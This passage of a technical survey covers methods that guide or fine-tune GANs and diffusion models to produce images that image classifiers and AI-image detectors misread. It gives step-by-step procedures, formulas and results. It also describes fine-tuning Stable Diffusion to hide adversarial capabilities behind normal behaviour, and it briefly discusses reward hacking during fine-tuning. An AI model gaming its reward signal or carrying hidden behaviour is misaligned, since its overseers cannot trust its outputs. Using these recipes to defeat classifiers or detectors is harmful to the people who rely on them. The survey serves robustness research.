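The PGD column shows that the networks had some robustness to small perturbations, but the comparison is rough. PGD was restricted to perturbations within a bound, but any wrong class counted as a success. The MNIST figure for PGD was the best published result at the time. Pixel noise helped on SVHN and hurt on CelebA, so most of the attack's strength came from the search through $z$.

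### Steering a diffusion model

An attacker who leaves a GAN's weights alone can influence the picture only through the latent vector and the label. With a diffusion model, an attacker can also intervene at each denoising step. The technique comes from classifier guidance, which Dhariwal and Nichol introduced in 2021 to make generated images match a requested class. After each denoising step, their sampler moves the image along the gradient of a classifier's log-probability for that class. An attacker can run the same procedure with the target classifier and a wrong class:

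1. Start from pure noise.
2. Run one denoising step, with the intended label as the diffusion model's input.
3. Compute the gradient of the target classifier's output with respect to the partly denoised image.
4. Move the image slightly in the direction that makes the target classifier wrong.
5. Return to step 2 until no noise is left.

The gradient pushes the image towards an error, and the next denoising step pulls it back towards a realistic picture of the intended class. Many of these attacks strengthen that pull with classifier-free guidance, which runs the diffusion model with and without the label and exaggerates the difference between the two noise predictions.

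One difficulty is that most of the intermediate images are noisy. Dhariwal and Nichol trained their classifier on noisy images, but an attacker has to use the target classifier as it is. The target was trained on clean images, so its gradients give little useful guidance while the image is still mostly noise.

Guidance can also edit an existing picture. The edited image can then take its label from the original, as in a perturbation attack, whereas an image made from noise has only the label it was intended to have.

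### AdvDiffuser

Chen, Gao and colleagues, in *AdvDiffuser* (2023), put PGD inside the sampling loop. Let $\tilde{x}_{t-1}$ be the image after a denoising step and $L(x,y)$ the target classifier's loss on $x$ with the intended label. They look for the most damaging image nearby:

$$\hat{x}_{t-1}=\arg\max_{x}\ L(x,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert x-\tilde{x}_{t-1}\rVert_2\le\varepsilon_t$$

To approximate it, they start at $u_0=\tilde{x}_{t-1}$ and repeat the step

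$$u_{i+1}=\Pi_{\varepsilon_t}\big(u_i+\operatorname{sign}\nabla_{u_i}L(u_i,y)\big)$$

until the classifier is wrong or the steps run out. The bound $\varepsilon_t$ is a fixed fraction of the diffusion model's own noise scale at that step. It therefore shrinks as the picture becomes clearer, and the remaining denoising steps can remove the most conspicuous traces of the attack. The bound applies to each step separately, so it does not limit how far the finished picture can be from any other image.

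On CIFAR-10, the method uses 100 denoising steps with one PGD step in each. On ImageNet, it uses 400 denoising steps with up to 25 PGD steps in each, so one image could need up to 10,000 classifier gradients. Stopping once the classifier misclassifies the image should avoid many of these.

Chen and colleagues tested images made from noise and images found by the GAN search against the same adversarially trained CelebA classifier. The images made from noise succeeded 99.1% of the time, compared with 91.1% for the GAN search, and took 12.8 seconds each instead of 23.6. Their Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images, was 8.4 instead of 15.6 (lower is better). The success rates are not directly comparable, because the 91.1% matches the rate published by Song and colleagues, which counts only images that people placed in the intended class, and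 Chen and colleagues describe no such check for their 99.1%.

To edit a reference image $x^{\text{ref}}$, they first compute a mask $m$ with Grad-CAM, a method that uses a classifier's gradients to highlight the regions behind its answer. The mask is close to 1 on the main object and close to 0 elsewhere. After every attacked step they blend in a copy of the reference image with the amount of noise appropriate to that step:

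$$x_{t-1}=m\odot x^{\text{ref}}_{t-1}+(1-m)\odot\hat{x}_{t-1}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The object stays mostly as it was, and the attack mainly alters its surroundings. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, this left three adversarially trained classifiers with between 0.2% and 0.6% accuracy. Under the best known attacks with an $\ell_\infty$ bound of 4 on the 0-to-255 scale, the same classifiers kept between 29.2% and 38.1%.

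The edits were also hard to see as measured by LPIPS, a common metric that compares two images by their features inside a neural network. They scored about 0.05, where 0 means the images are identical. On CIFAR-10, three of the most robust published classifiers had over 80% accuracy under $\ell_2$ attacks but only about 10% or 12% under this attack. Chen and colleagues label the 10% and 12% figures as success rates, but the figures fit the paper's other results only if they are the accuracy that remained.

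### AdvDiff

The sign in a PGD step discards the size of the gradient, so every pixel moves by the same amount however little it matters. Dai, Liang and Xiao, in *AdvDiff* (2024), argue that this disturbs the sampling process and spoils the pictures. Their replacement is

$$x^{*}_{t-1}=x_{t-1}+s\,\sigma_t^2\,\nabla_{x_{t-1}}\log p_f(y'\mid x_{t-1})$$

where $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the noise that the sampler adds at step $t$, and $s$ sets the strength of the attack.

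The factor $\sigma_t^2$ follows from treating the attack as a sampling problem. An ordinary denoising step draws the next image from a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma_t^2$. To favour images that the target assigns to $y'$, multiply that density by $p_f(y'\mid x)$. Close to $\mu$, the logarithm of this probability is roughly a constant plus $g\cdot(x-\mu)$, where $g$ is its gradient. Completing the square then gives

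$$-\frac{\lVert x-\mu\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2}+g\cdot(x-\mu)=-\frac{\lVert x-(\mu+\sigma_t^2 g)\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2}+\text{constant}$$

This is a Gaussian with the same variance and a mean shifted by $\sigma_t^2 g$. The shift at each step therefore scales with the variance of the sampler's own noise. It also shrinks once the target is confident in $y'$, because the gradient becomes small.

The derivation assumes that $p_f(y'\mid x)$ means something when $x$ is noisy, and Dai and colleagues found that guidance had little effect early in sampling. They therefore added a second technique that uses the finished picture $x_0$, which the target can read properly. After a complete run, they change the starting noise and sample again:

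$$x_T\leftarrow x_T+a\,\bar{\sigma}_T^2\,\nabla_{x_0}\log p_f(y'\mid x_0)$$

Here $a$ is another strength setting, and $\bar{\sigma}_T^2$ is a variance from the noise schedule. The method takes the gradient with respect to the finished picture and applies it directly to the noise, without a backward pass through the sampler. This saves compute but is crude, because changing one number in the noise does not simply change the same number in the picture. The method samples ten times on MNIST and five times on ImageNet.

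The table gives their ImageNet results against a ResNet-50 classifier. They searched BigGAN, a large class-conditional GAN, using a method like Song and colleagues'.

| Attack | Success, ordinary training | Success, adversarial training | FID | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent search in BigGAN | 96.8% | 81.5% | 25.4 | 11.2 |
| AdvDiffuser | 95.4% | 90.6% | 26.8 | 38.6 |
| AdvDiff | 99.8% | 92.4% | 16.2 | 9.2 |

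Without an attack, BigGAN's images had an FID of 19.3 and the diffusion model's had 12.3, so part of AdvDiff's lead over the GAN search comes from a better generator. Dai and colleagues produced the AdvDiffuser row with their own implementation of that method, which may not match the original. On MNIST, AdvDiff fooled two adversarially trained networks in 88.6% and 86.5% of attempts, compared with 79.4% and 75.1% for the GAN search.

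These rates count every misclassified image, even if it doesn't show the intended class. Dai and colleagues point out that this inflates the rates for GAN search, which often generates images of the wrong class. A GAN's latent vector is short, and a small change to it can alter the whole picture, including what it depicts. With a diffusion model, the attack makes many small changes to the image or a compressed version of it, and the model can correct each one before the next. This is a plausible reason to expect fewer images of the wrong class from diffusion models, but only human labelling can confirm it.

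### Showing the classifier a cleaner image

Kollovieh and colleagues deal with the noise problem at every step. Their method, ScoreAG, asks the target about an estimate of the finished picture instead of the noisy image $x_t$. In the notation of Ho and colleagues, where $\hat{n}$ is the noise that the model predicts, this estimate is

$$\hat{x}_0=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-a_t}\;\hat{n}}{\sqrt{a_t}}$$

Ideally, the guidance would use the average of $p_f(y'\mid x_0)$ over all the clean pictures that $x_t$ might become. Computing that average would require many complete sampling runs at every step, so Kollovieh and colleagues use the value at the single picture $\hat{x}_0$ instead. The approximation is rough at the start, when $x_t$ could still become many different pictures, and improves as the noise disappears.

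This makes the guidance more meaningful but also slower, because $\hat{n}$ depends on $x_t$ and the gradient has to pass back through the diffusion network as well as the classifier. An attack on an ImageNet image took 79.34 seconds on an A100 GPU, compared with 15.00 seconds for sampling from the same model without guidance.

ScoreAG edits a given picture $x^{\text{ref}}$ by adding a second gradient that reduces $\lVert x^{\text{ref}}-\hat{x}_0\rVert^2$. Separate strength settings control the attack and the closeness to the source, and neither sets a hard limit. In one example, the edit removed a small fish beside a tiger shark, and the classifier's prediction changed to hammerhead. The image still showed a tiger shark, although some pixel values had changed by 188 on the 0-to-255 scale, far outside any normal perturbation bound.

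Edits reduced the accuracy of undefended classifiers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet to 0%. Several strong adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers kept between 38% and 48% accuracy, compared with 68% to 72% under one of the PGD variants from AutoAttack with the usual $\ell_\infty$ bound. On high-resolution ImageNet pictures, two robust classifiers kept only 2.5% and 4.1%. Some of the edits' advantage comes from being allowed to change the image more.

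Kollovieh and colleagues tested both modes with human labelers. Most people agreed with the label for 94% of the edited images, but for only 70% of the adversarial images made from noise. The same generator without guidance also scored 94%, so the attack accounts for the drop, though not necessarily by distorting the pictures. The test included generated images only if the classifier's answer differed from the intended label. If the generator draws the wrong class, a classifier that recognizes the picture correctly will disagree with the label, so the picture passes the filter. Filtering therefore raises the share of the generator's own mistakes, as it will in any attack from noise that keeps only its successes.

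### ScoreAdv

*ScoreAdv* (Huang and Tang, 2025) combines the guidance formula of AdvDiff with the optional reference image of AdvDiffuser. It uses 1,000 denoising steps and three rounds of changes to the starting noise. Its main new component is the mask, which it computes with Score-CAM. Score-CAM needs no gradients because it measures how much each of the classifier's internal feature maps raises a class's score when the map is used to cover parts of the image. Replacing Score-CAM with Grad-CAM lowered the success rate against ResNet-50 from 97.6% to 92.6% and raised FID from 44.9 to 56.8.

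ScoreAdv's gains over earlier attacks are less clear. With full access to the target, it had a higher success rate than AdvDiff against three of four ImageNet classifiers (97.6% vs. 92.1%, 100% vs. 94.7%, and 93.4% vs. 91.4%) but a slightly lower one against the fourth, a vision transformer (88.7% vs. 90.1%). Its image quality was only marginally better than AdvDiffuser's, with an FID of 44.9 vs. 45.4 and an LPIPS of 0.124 vs. 0.137.

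The scores of rival methods also vary between papers. AdvDiff's success rate against ResNet-50 is 99.8% in its own paper and 92.1% here, and AdvDiffuser's FID is 26.8 in Dai and colleagues' tests and 45.4 here. Differences in settings and implementation can evidently change scores by more than the improvements new papers report.

Huang and Tang extended the method to face recognition, where they compute the gradient on the estimated clean image because the noisy one is a poor input for the target model. The same argument applies to classifiers, but they still use the noisy image when attacking those.

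### Perturbing fewer steps

In *TAIGen*, Roy, Jain and colleagues (2025) add noise to a given image, denoise it, and perturb it only during a short stretch of the denoising, around what they call the mixing step, when changes strongly affect the result. The stretch covers 20 of 100 steps on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and as few as three on CelebA-HQ, a set of high-resolution face images. The sampler still runs the other steps, so the method saves computation mainly by needing fewer classifier gradients. At each perturbed step, TAIGen makes several updates using the sign of the gradient, with different masks for the red channel and for the green and blue channels.

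Their tests on CelebA-HQ show the drawback of using fewer steps. They measure image quality by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels, where a higher value means the image is closer to the source.

| Perturbed steps | Bound on the 0-to-255 scale | Success | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | – | 32.20 |
| 27 to 22 | 4 | 99.7% | 28.44 |
| 21 to 17 | 4 | 99.6% | 29.19 |
| 20 to 18 | 4 | 77.8% | 30.83 |
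| 19 only | 8 | 37.8% | 31.53 |

PSNR falls below 30 in both settings where success is nearly perfect, although Roy and colleagues state that it stays above 30 on every dataset. On ImageNet, with full access to the target, TAIGen succeeded in 50.0% to 94.8% of attempts depending on the classifier, while PGD always succeeded. TAIGen is intended, however, for classifiers that the attacker cannot inspect. Generating an image took 12 seconds, or 6.6 seconds if the attack stopped as soon as it worked.

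### Searching through the denoising steps

Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IDATA*, return to something closer to the GAN search. Instead of nudging the image at every step, they optimise a single perturbation of one latent and judge it by the finished picture. The attack edits a given image with Stable Diffusion, a model that works on a compressed version of the picture:

1. Convert the image into its compressed form and run the diffusion process forwards to step 20 of 50.
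2. Add a perturbation $\delta$ to the low-frequency part of the result, which holds broad shapes rather than fine texture.
3. Denoise back to a finished picture.
4. Compute a loss that rewards fooling the classifier and penalises LPIPS distance from the original.
5. Send the gradient back through all the denoising steps to update $\delta$, and repeat steps 2 to 5 for a total of 20 rounds.

The gradient in step 5 normally requires the computer to store the intermediate results of every denoising step. Pan and colleagues avoid this by processing two copies of the latent, $v$ and $w$, that depend on each other. Leaving out a reversible mixing operation, one denoising step is

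$$v'=p_t v+q_t\,\hat{n}(w),\qquad w'=p_t w+q_t\,\hat{n}(v')$$

where $p_t$ and $q_t$ are fixed numbers and $\hat{n}$ is the predicted noise. Anyone who has $v'$ and $w'$ can first recover $w=(w'-q_t\hat{n}(v'))/p_t$ and then $v=(v'-q_t\hat{n}(w))/p_t$. The computer can therefore discard the intermediate results and recalculate them when it needs them. Peak memory fell from 37.9 to 13.1 gigabytes.

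Pan and colleagues report success rates between 96.3% and 97.7% on four classifiers when the attack has full access to the target. These rates include images that the classifier got wrong before the attack, which made up 7.3% of the set for ResNet-50. Restricting $\delta$ to low frequencies made the edits less visible, reducing LPIPS from 0.162 to 0.143. Pan and colleagues also say the restriction helps the attack fool other classifiers, but in their own comparison, adding it lowered the average success rate from 67.1% to 64.4%.

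### The cost of each new image

These attacks require no training beyond that of the ordinary generator, and they can switch to a new target classifier immediately. But each image needs its own search or guided sampling run, with access to the gradients of the target or a substitute.

| Attack | Starts from | Work for each image | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | noise | repeated GAN passes and gradients | 23.6 s (CelebA) |
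| Chen and colleagues | noise or image | 400 denoising steps, up to 25 gradients in each | 38.6 s (ImageNet) |
| Dai and colleagues | noise | 5 guided sampling runs | 9.2 s (ImageNet) |
| Kollovieh and colleagues | noise or image | 1,000 denoising steps, gradients through the diffusion network | 79.3 s (ImageNet) |
| Huang and Tang | noise or image | 3 guided runs of 1,000 steps | – |
| Roy and colleagues | image | 100 denoising steps, 20 of them perturbed | 6.6 to 12 s (ImageNet) |
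| Pan and colleagues | image | 20 rounds of 20 denoising steps, with gradients through all of them | – |

The times come from different laboratories and hardware, so only large differences are meaningful. Even AdvDiff, at 9.2 seconds per image, is much slower than AutoAttack, which took 0.5 seconds per image in the same tests, or AdvGAN, which needs only a single forward pass. At 9.2 seconds each, generating 50,000 images one after another would take more than five days. That is manageable for testing a finished classifier, but in adversarial training a defender would have to generate new images repeatedly as the classifier changes.

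## Training a generator's weights to fool a classifier

An attacker can avoid repeating this work for each image by adding the target classifier's error to the generator's training loss. After training, the generator turns each new latent vector and class label into an image that the classifier will probably misclassify.

Besides rewarding the classifier's errors, training has to keep the generator's pictures recognisable and in the intended class. If the loss rewarded only errors, the generator could lower it by producing a smudge, or by drawing an 8 when asked for a 3. Some methods use a discriminator to discourage this, while others limit how far the pictures or the weights can move from those of the original generator.

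### Adding a classifier's error to a GAN's loss

Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, start from a GAN that takes a class label and keep its discriminator. Let $\hat{x}=G(z,y)$ be the image that the generator makes from latent vector $z$ and intended label $y$, and let $f_c(\hat{x})$ be the target classifier's score for class $c$. If any wrong answer will do, the attack loss is

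$$\ell_{\text{untargeted}}=f_y(\hat{x})-\max_{c\ne y}f_c(\hat{x})$$

If the attacker wants a particular wrong class $t$, it is

$$\ell_{\text{targeted}}=\max_{c\ne t}f_c(\hat{x})-f_t(\hat{x})$$

Suppose the generator draws a 3, and the classifier's highest scores are 7 for "3", 4 for "8" and 1 for "5". The untargeted loss is 7 − 4 = 3. The targeted loss is also 3 if the attacker wants "8", but 6 if the attacker wants "5". Either loss is negative when the attack succeeds, and its size is the margin of success or failure.

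The target classifier's weights stay fixed, and the gradient passes back through it into the generator. The untargeted loss uses $y$ as the true label, so it is only meaningful if the image shows $y$. The ordinary GAN loss has to encourage this because the attack loss does not. In the MNIST experiments, the GAN loss combines a realism score with an auxiliary classifier's check on the class.

### Why realism and deception conflict

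Dunn and colleagues found that adding the attack loss to the ordinary loss severely impaired training. To see why, they computed the cosine of the angle between the two losses' gradients with respect to the generator's weights. The cosine is 1 if both losses would change the weights in the same direction and −1 if they would change them in opposite directions. Two random directions in a space with so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so their cosine would almost never be further from zero than 0.001. In a GAN trained on both losses from the start, the cosine drifted towards −1.

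A small calculation shows how much damage this does. Let $g_o$ and $g_a$ be the gradients of the ordinary loss and the attack loss, with angle $\theta$ between them. A small step of size $\eta$ against their sum changes the ordinary loss by approximately

$$-\eta\,\lVert g_o\rVert\big(\lVert g_o\rVert+\lVert g_a\rVert\cos\theta\big)$$

When $\cos\theta=-1$, the two gradients point in opposite directions, so the step lowers the loss with the longer gradient and raises the other. The attack loss therefore rises only if $g_o$ is the longer gradient.

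The goals of fooling the classifier and producing a realistic digit conflict somewhat, because the strokes that make a digit look like a 3 to the discriminator are mostly the same ones that raise the target classifier's score for "3". The quickest way to lower that score is to spoil those strokes. A useful generator has to find less obvious changes that affect the classifier but leave the digit readable.

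### Three changes to the training

Dunn and colleagues first train the GAN on the ordinary loss alone and add the attack loss only once the GAN generates good digits. They reason that nearly every image has adversarial examples close by, so a generator that already produces realistic images should need only a small change to produce realistic adversarial ones. The gradients of the two losses conflicted much less after pretraining. An attacker can also start from any published GAN and skip the most computationally intensive part of the training.

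They also replace the sum of the two losses with a product:

$$\ell_{\text{finetune}}=s(\ell_{\text{ordinary}})\cdot s(\ell_{\text{attack}}),\qquad s(\ell)=\begin{cases}1+e^{\ell} & \text{if }\ell\le 0\\ 2+\ell & \text{if }\ell>0\end{cases}$$

Here $\ell_{\text{attack}}$ is either of the two attack losses. The full formula lets the attacker adjust the threshold at which an image counts as fooling the classifier, but Dunn and colleagues leave it at zero. The function $s$ is linear above zero and flattens out towards 1 below it, so making a misclassified image even more misclassified barely lowers $s$. In a plain sum, the attack loss would keep pushing the generator just as hard after the image was misclassified.

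The table shows this calculation for an image whose ordinary loss is 0, so that $s(\ell_{\text{ordinary}})=2$. The last two columns give the factor by which the product rule multiplies each loss's gradient.

| Attack loss | Combined loss | Factor on realism gradient | Factor on attack gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 × 5 = 10 | 5 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 2 | 2 |
| −3 | 2 × 1.050 ≈ 2.10 | 1.05 | 0.10 |
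| −6 | 2 × 1.002 ≈ 2.005 | 1.002 | 0.005 |

Moving the margin from 3 to −3 lowers the loss by 7.9, while moving it from −3 to −6 lowers it by less than 0.1. Once the margin reaches −3, the gradient therefore comes almost entirely from the realism term. The function flattens that term in the same way. In the attack loss, zero is where the classifier's answer changes, but it is a more arbitrary threshold for realism because the realism score comes from a Wasserstein GAN. The discriminator in a Wasserstein GAN gives an unbounded score instead of a probability, and adding a constant to all its scores would leave its own loss unchanged.

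Even with this loss, the attack gradient dominated. The share of misclassified images rose quickly to almost 100%, but the images became noticeably unrealistic. Dunn and colleagues therefore use the combined loss only at a random fraction of the training steps, which they call the attack rate and set to 0.1. Raising it makes the generator fool the classifier more often, and lowering it makes the pictures more realistic. Fine-tuning then repeats the following steps:

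1. Draw a batch of latent vectors and labels, and generate the images.
2. Update the discriminator on real and generated images.
3. With probability 0.1, compute the combined loss. Otherwise, compute the ordinary loss alone.
4. Update the generator's weights with the gradient of that loss.

### Results on MNIST

The main target was the certified MNIST classifier by Wong and Kolter that Song and colleagues had also attacked. Dunn and colleagues trained one generator for untargeted attacks and one for each of the ten possible wrong answers.

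They kept the images that produced the desired error and had crowd workers label them. For the untargeted attack, the workers saw the intended digit in 80% of cases. The same GAN without fine-tuning also produced some misclassified images, but workers saw the intended digit in only 66% of those. For targeted attacks, the averages were 80% with fine-tuning and 58% without. As in the tests by Kollovieh and colleagues, keeping only the misclassified images also keeps those where the generator drew the wrong thing. Fine-tuning adds images that show the intended digit but fool the classifier, so a larger share of the kept images are adversarial.

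The 80% is a share of the images that had already fooled the classifier, so the success rate per generated image is lower. Song and colleagues' 88.8% against the same classifier is the same kind of share, so the two figures are roughly comparable, and the latent search is somewhat better at keeping the digit intact. Both figures are far higher than the rates for an earlier generator by Sharif and colleagues, who used a similar approach. Dunn and colleagues report that it succeeded in 8.34% of cases against a less robust classifier, and in 0.83% when digits that people probably could not read were excluded.

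The search allowed 100 seconds for each pair of digits. It failed completely for one pair, finding no image with intended label 0 that the classifier labelled as 1.

To check that the generator was not copying training images, Dunn and colleagues picked ten adversarial digits that looked similar to the training set and searched it for the nearest match to each. The smallest distance in the $\ell_\infty$ norm was 0.838, while a typical perturbation bound is about 0.1. The smallest number of differing pixels was 508 out of 784, while a typical attack that limits this number changes fewer than 40. The images therefore lie well outside the neighbourhoods covered by certificates of robustness to such small perturbations.

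The images also transferred to other classifiers, but very unevenly. Dunn and colleagues made about 20,000 untargeted images to fool each of six classifiers and tested them on the other five. One certified classifier mislabelled between 48% and 68% of the images made to fool the others. For the remaining pairs, the rate ranged from 1.3% to 47.6%. There is no baseline rate for ordinary generated images, so the highest rates may partly reflect a classifier that does badly on generated digits in general.

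### Where the speedup comes from

Dunn and colleagues report that their fine-tuned generator is 400 to 2,000 times faster than Song and colleagues' latent search. This figure appears to come from counting network passes rather than from timing. The search takes 100 to 500 iterations per image, each with a forward and a backward pass through both the generator and the classifier, for a total of 400 to 2,000 passes, while the fine-tuned generator needs only one.

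The count leaves out the fine-tuning, which took 45,000 iterations on batches of 100 images. If each image needed a forward and a backward pass through both the generator and the discriminator, fine-tuning took about 18 million passes, as many as the latent search would need for 9,000 to 45,000 images. Fine-tuning is therefore worthwhile for producing hundreds of thousands of images, as in adversarial training, but not for producing a few hundred to test a classifier.

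### Results on ImageNet

Pretraining made it practical to attack an ImageNet classifier. Dunn and colleagues took a published BigGAN, which had needed about 100,000 training steps, and fine-tuned it against ResNet-152. In the untargeted case, the classifier mislabeled more than 99% of the generated images within 40 steps of fine-tuning.

Targeted attacks were much harder. After about 100 steps, the classifier typically assigned just over 10% of the images to the chosen class, such as "tabby cat" or "slug". Image quality also fell sharply. Dunn and colleagues measured it by the Inception Score, which is high when a standard ImageNet classifier labels each image confidently and the labels vary widely across the set. The score typically fell from 70, better than the best GANs of mid-2018, to 12, about the level of mid-2017. They speculate that the discriminator could restore some of the lost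 realism with longer fine-tuning.

The drop in the score may exaggerate the visible damage, because images made to confuse one ImageNet classifier can also confuse the one that computes the score. But it is just as possible that some of the 99% no longer show their intended class, since nobody labelled the ImageNet pictures. The ImageNet results show that a large generator can learn to fool a large classifier very quickly, but not how many of its images are adversarial examples.

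### AT-GAN: staying close to the original picture

Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *AT-GAN*, also fine-tune a pretrained GAN but drop the discriminator once pretraining is over. They keep a frozen copy of the original generator, $G_0$, and train a second copy, $G$, on two losses:

$$L_a=\mathbb{E}_z\big[-\log p_f(t\mid G(z,y))\big]$$

$$L_d=\mathbb{E}_z\big[\lVert G_0(z,y)+\rho-G(z,y)\rVert_2\big]$$

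The new generator is trained to minimise a weighted sum of two losses, $L_a$ and $L_d$. $L_a$ falls as the target classifier becomes more confident in the wrong class $t$. $L_d$ is the distance between the new generator's image and the original generator's image for the same latent vector and label, with a little random noise $\rho$ added to the original generator's image.

A discriminator accepts any realistic picture, so Dunn and colleagues' generator can move to a completely different 3 if that fools the classifier. AT-GAN's loss instead penalizes distance from the particular 3 that the original generator produced from the same latent vector. Dunn and colleagues object that this penalty restricts the images without setting a firm limit on how far they move. They are right, but the penalty helps anyone who needs correct labels, because if the original picture was a clear 3 and the new one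 is close to it, the new one probably still shows a 3. Each AT-GAN image is something like a perturbed version of a generated image, with the perturbation built into the generator's weights.

Wang and colleagues tested AT-GAN on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and the CelebA faces. The table gives the range of success rates against several networks adversarially trained with a multi-step attack such as PGD.

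| Dataset | PGD | Latent search | AT-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (4 networks) | 5.9–81.1% | 44.5–87.8% | 90.0–99.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST (4 networks) | 28.8–34.7% | 80.0–84.6% | 91.6–93.5% |
| CelebA (3 networks) | 10.5–11.4% | 81.6–90.6% | 97.8–99.6% |

AT-GAN did best against all of these networks. Its lead over the latent search may come partly from a difference in how errors were counted, because Wang and colleagues counted every image that the classifier placed outside its intended class, without having people check the labels. Against networks with ordinary training, AT-GAN had no such lead over PGD, which reached 100% success on three of the four MNIST networks.

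Once trained, AT-GAN made 1,000 MNIST images in 0.2 seconds. PGD took 1.8 seconds, only nine times as long, while the latent search took at least two and a half minutes, or at least 750 times as long. The measured speedup over the search is in line with the count by Dunn and colleagues.

The images transferred better to undefended classifiers than to defended ones. On MNIST, images made for one network fooled a second network 65.3% of the time when the second had ordinary training, but only 17.2% of the time when it had multi-step adversarial training. The latent search fooled that defended network 20.1% of the time, and PGD fooled it 4.1% of the time.

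Wang and colleagues also offer a proof that AT-GAN's images have almost the same distribution as the original generator's, as long as each picture stays close enough to its counterpart. The proof wrongly assumes that a small distance between two pictures implies a small difference between two probability densities. The attack's success also contradicts the conclusion. One of the undefended MNIST networks mislabels 0.9% of real digits but 98.7% of AT-GAN's, so comparing its prediction with the intended label separates the two kinds of image almost perfectly. People may still find both kinds equally realistic, but only a test with people could establish that.

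### Fine-tuning a diffusion model through its denoising steps

A GAN produces its image in one pass, so the classifier's gradient reaches the generator's weights directly. A diffusion model uses the same weights at every denoising step, and running the gradient back through all the steps takes a lot of memory. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) introduces DRaFT, a method that adjusts a diffusion model to raise any score that has a gradient. Running the gradient through every step trained the model well, but using only the last few steps worked better. The paper mostly uses scores that predict human preferences.

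With 50 denoising steps, sending the gradient back through all of them raised a preference score from 0.270 to 0.303. Sending it back through only the last five raised the score to 0.350, and through only the last step, to 0.347. Clark and colleagues suggest that using all the steps does less well because gradients can grow out of control over long chains of steps. An adjustment learned at the last step still changes the whole sampling process because it applies at every step. In their tests, the adjusted weights had to be used for at least 10 to 20 steps to change the image substantially.

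DRaFT also keeps the original weights fixed. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which computes $Wx+BAx$ instead of $Wx$ for a layer with weight matrix $W$, and trains only $A$ and $B$. These two matrices contain far fewer numbers than $W$. Multiplying $BA$ by a number between 0 and 1 weakens the effect of the fine-tuning without retraining.

In one experiment, Clark and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion for a mouse, a dog or a bear, and trained it to increase a ResNet-50's confidence that the image showed a cat. The resulting animals mostly kept their shapes but gained cat-like textures, which fits earlier evidence that ImageNet classifiers rely heavily on texture. Clark and colleagues show example images but give no success rate. The labels of such images need checking, because the more a mouse's fur looks like a cat's, the less obvious it is that the classifier has made a mistake.

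Fine-tuning can also train a generator to fool a network by accident. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, study reward hacking, in which fine-tuning raises a preference score while the pictures get worse. They describe it as an adversarial attack on the network that computes the score. During a DRaFT run, they measured how far the score dropped when they moved each image slightly in the worst direction. As this drop grew, the images scored lower on two other preference measures, with correlations of −0.80 and −0.67. To prevent this, they train on the lowest score in a small neighbourhood of each image, so that the generator no longer benefits from isolated peaks in the score.

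Their result also suggests a risk in training adversarial generators. If a fixed neural network judges realism, the generator can learn during fine-tuning to fool that network as well as the target classifier. The discriminator used by Dunn and colleagues is less vulnerable to this because it keeps training alongside the generator.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment*, found that realism and deception also conflict in diffusion models. An attack optimized for both at once could raise its success rate by letting the picture drift from the source image. They therefore separate the two goals, first training LoRA weights to reproduce a given image even when its latent vector is disturbed, then attacking by changing the latent vector or the encoded text prompt. The weights learn only to preserve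 the given image, so each new image needs its own training and attack.

*Where Detectors Fail* (2026) trains a generator's LoRA weights to produce images that fool a detector, which estimates whether an image is AI-generated. The loss has one term for the detector's errors and another, with an adjustable weight, that keeps the images visually plausible. The labels are unusually reliable because every image comes from a generator, so "fake" is correct whatever the picture shows.

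### CRAFTed-Diffusion: staying close to the original weights

Beerens and Higham (2025), in *Embedding Hidden Adversarial Capabilities in Pre-Trained Diffusion Models*, fine-tune Stable Diffusion v2 so that it looks and works like the original but produces images that a classifier misreads. *Deceptive Diffusion*, which Beerens had worked on earlier, trained a model from scratch on attacked images. Fine-tuning a finished model takes far less computation. Their method, CRAFTed-Diffusion, changes only the U-Net, the part of the model that predicts the noise, and attacks one class at a time:

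1. Draw eight samples of starting noise, with a prompt such as "Photo of a tench" (a freshwater fish).
2. Run the first 10 of 20 denoising steps without computing gradients.
3. At each of the last 10 steps, estimate the finished picture and compute the gradient that makes an Inception-v3 classifier less confident in the intended label.
4. Add up the gradients from these steps.
5. Update the U-Net's weights, using two projections to keep them near the original.

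The early steps mainly set the picture's shape and content, and the later ones fill in details. Beerens and Higham expect the details to matter more for the attack, so they leave the early steps unchanged.

The loss has no term for realism. Only the limit on the weights protects the pictures. Let $\theta_0$ be the original weights, $\theta$ the current ones, $d=\theta-\theta_0$ the difference and $\eta=0.05$ the largest distance allowed. When the length of $d$ exceeds 98% of $\eta$, the method removes the part of the gradient $g$ that lies along $d$:

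$$\tilde{g}=g-\frac{g\cdot d}{\lVert d\rVert_2^2}\,d$$

The result is perpendicular to $d$, so the update moves sideways along the limit instead of pushing against it. If the new weights are still too far away, the method scales the difference back:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta_0+\eta\,\frac{\theta-\theta_0}{\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert_2}$$

This is PGD's projection applied to weights instead of pixels. The limit is very tight, since a total distance of 0.05 across the U-Net's roughly 865 million weights is a typical change of less than two millionths per weight. Unlike PGD's bound, however, it does not guarantee that the pixels change only slightly, because many tiny weight changes can add up to a visible change in the image.

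Beerens and Higham trained a separate model for each of ten ImageNet classes and generated 100 images per class with each model. The table shows how often Inception-v3 recognised the attacked class before and after fine-tuning. It also gives the FID between the original model's images of that class and those from the model fine-tuned to attack it, and the range of FIDs for the same class under the nine models that attack other classes.

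| Attacked class | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | FID | FID under the other nine models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tench | 0.90 | 0.03 | 89.6 | 29.7–48.2 |
| English springer | 0.98 | 0.28 | 104.4 | 36.9–52.2 |
| Gas pump | 0.62 | 0.40 | 75.5 | 49.2–65.0 |
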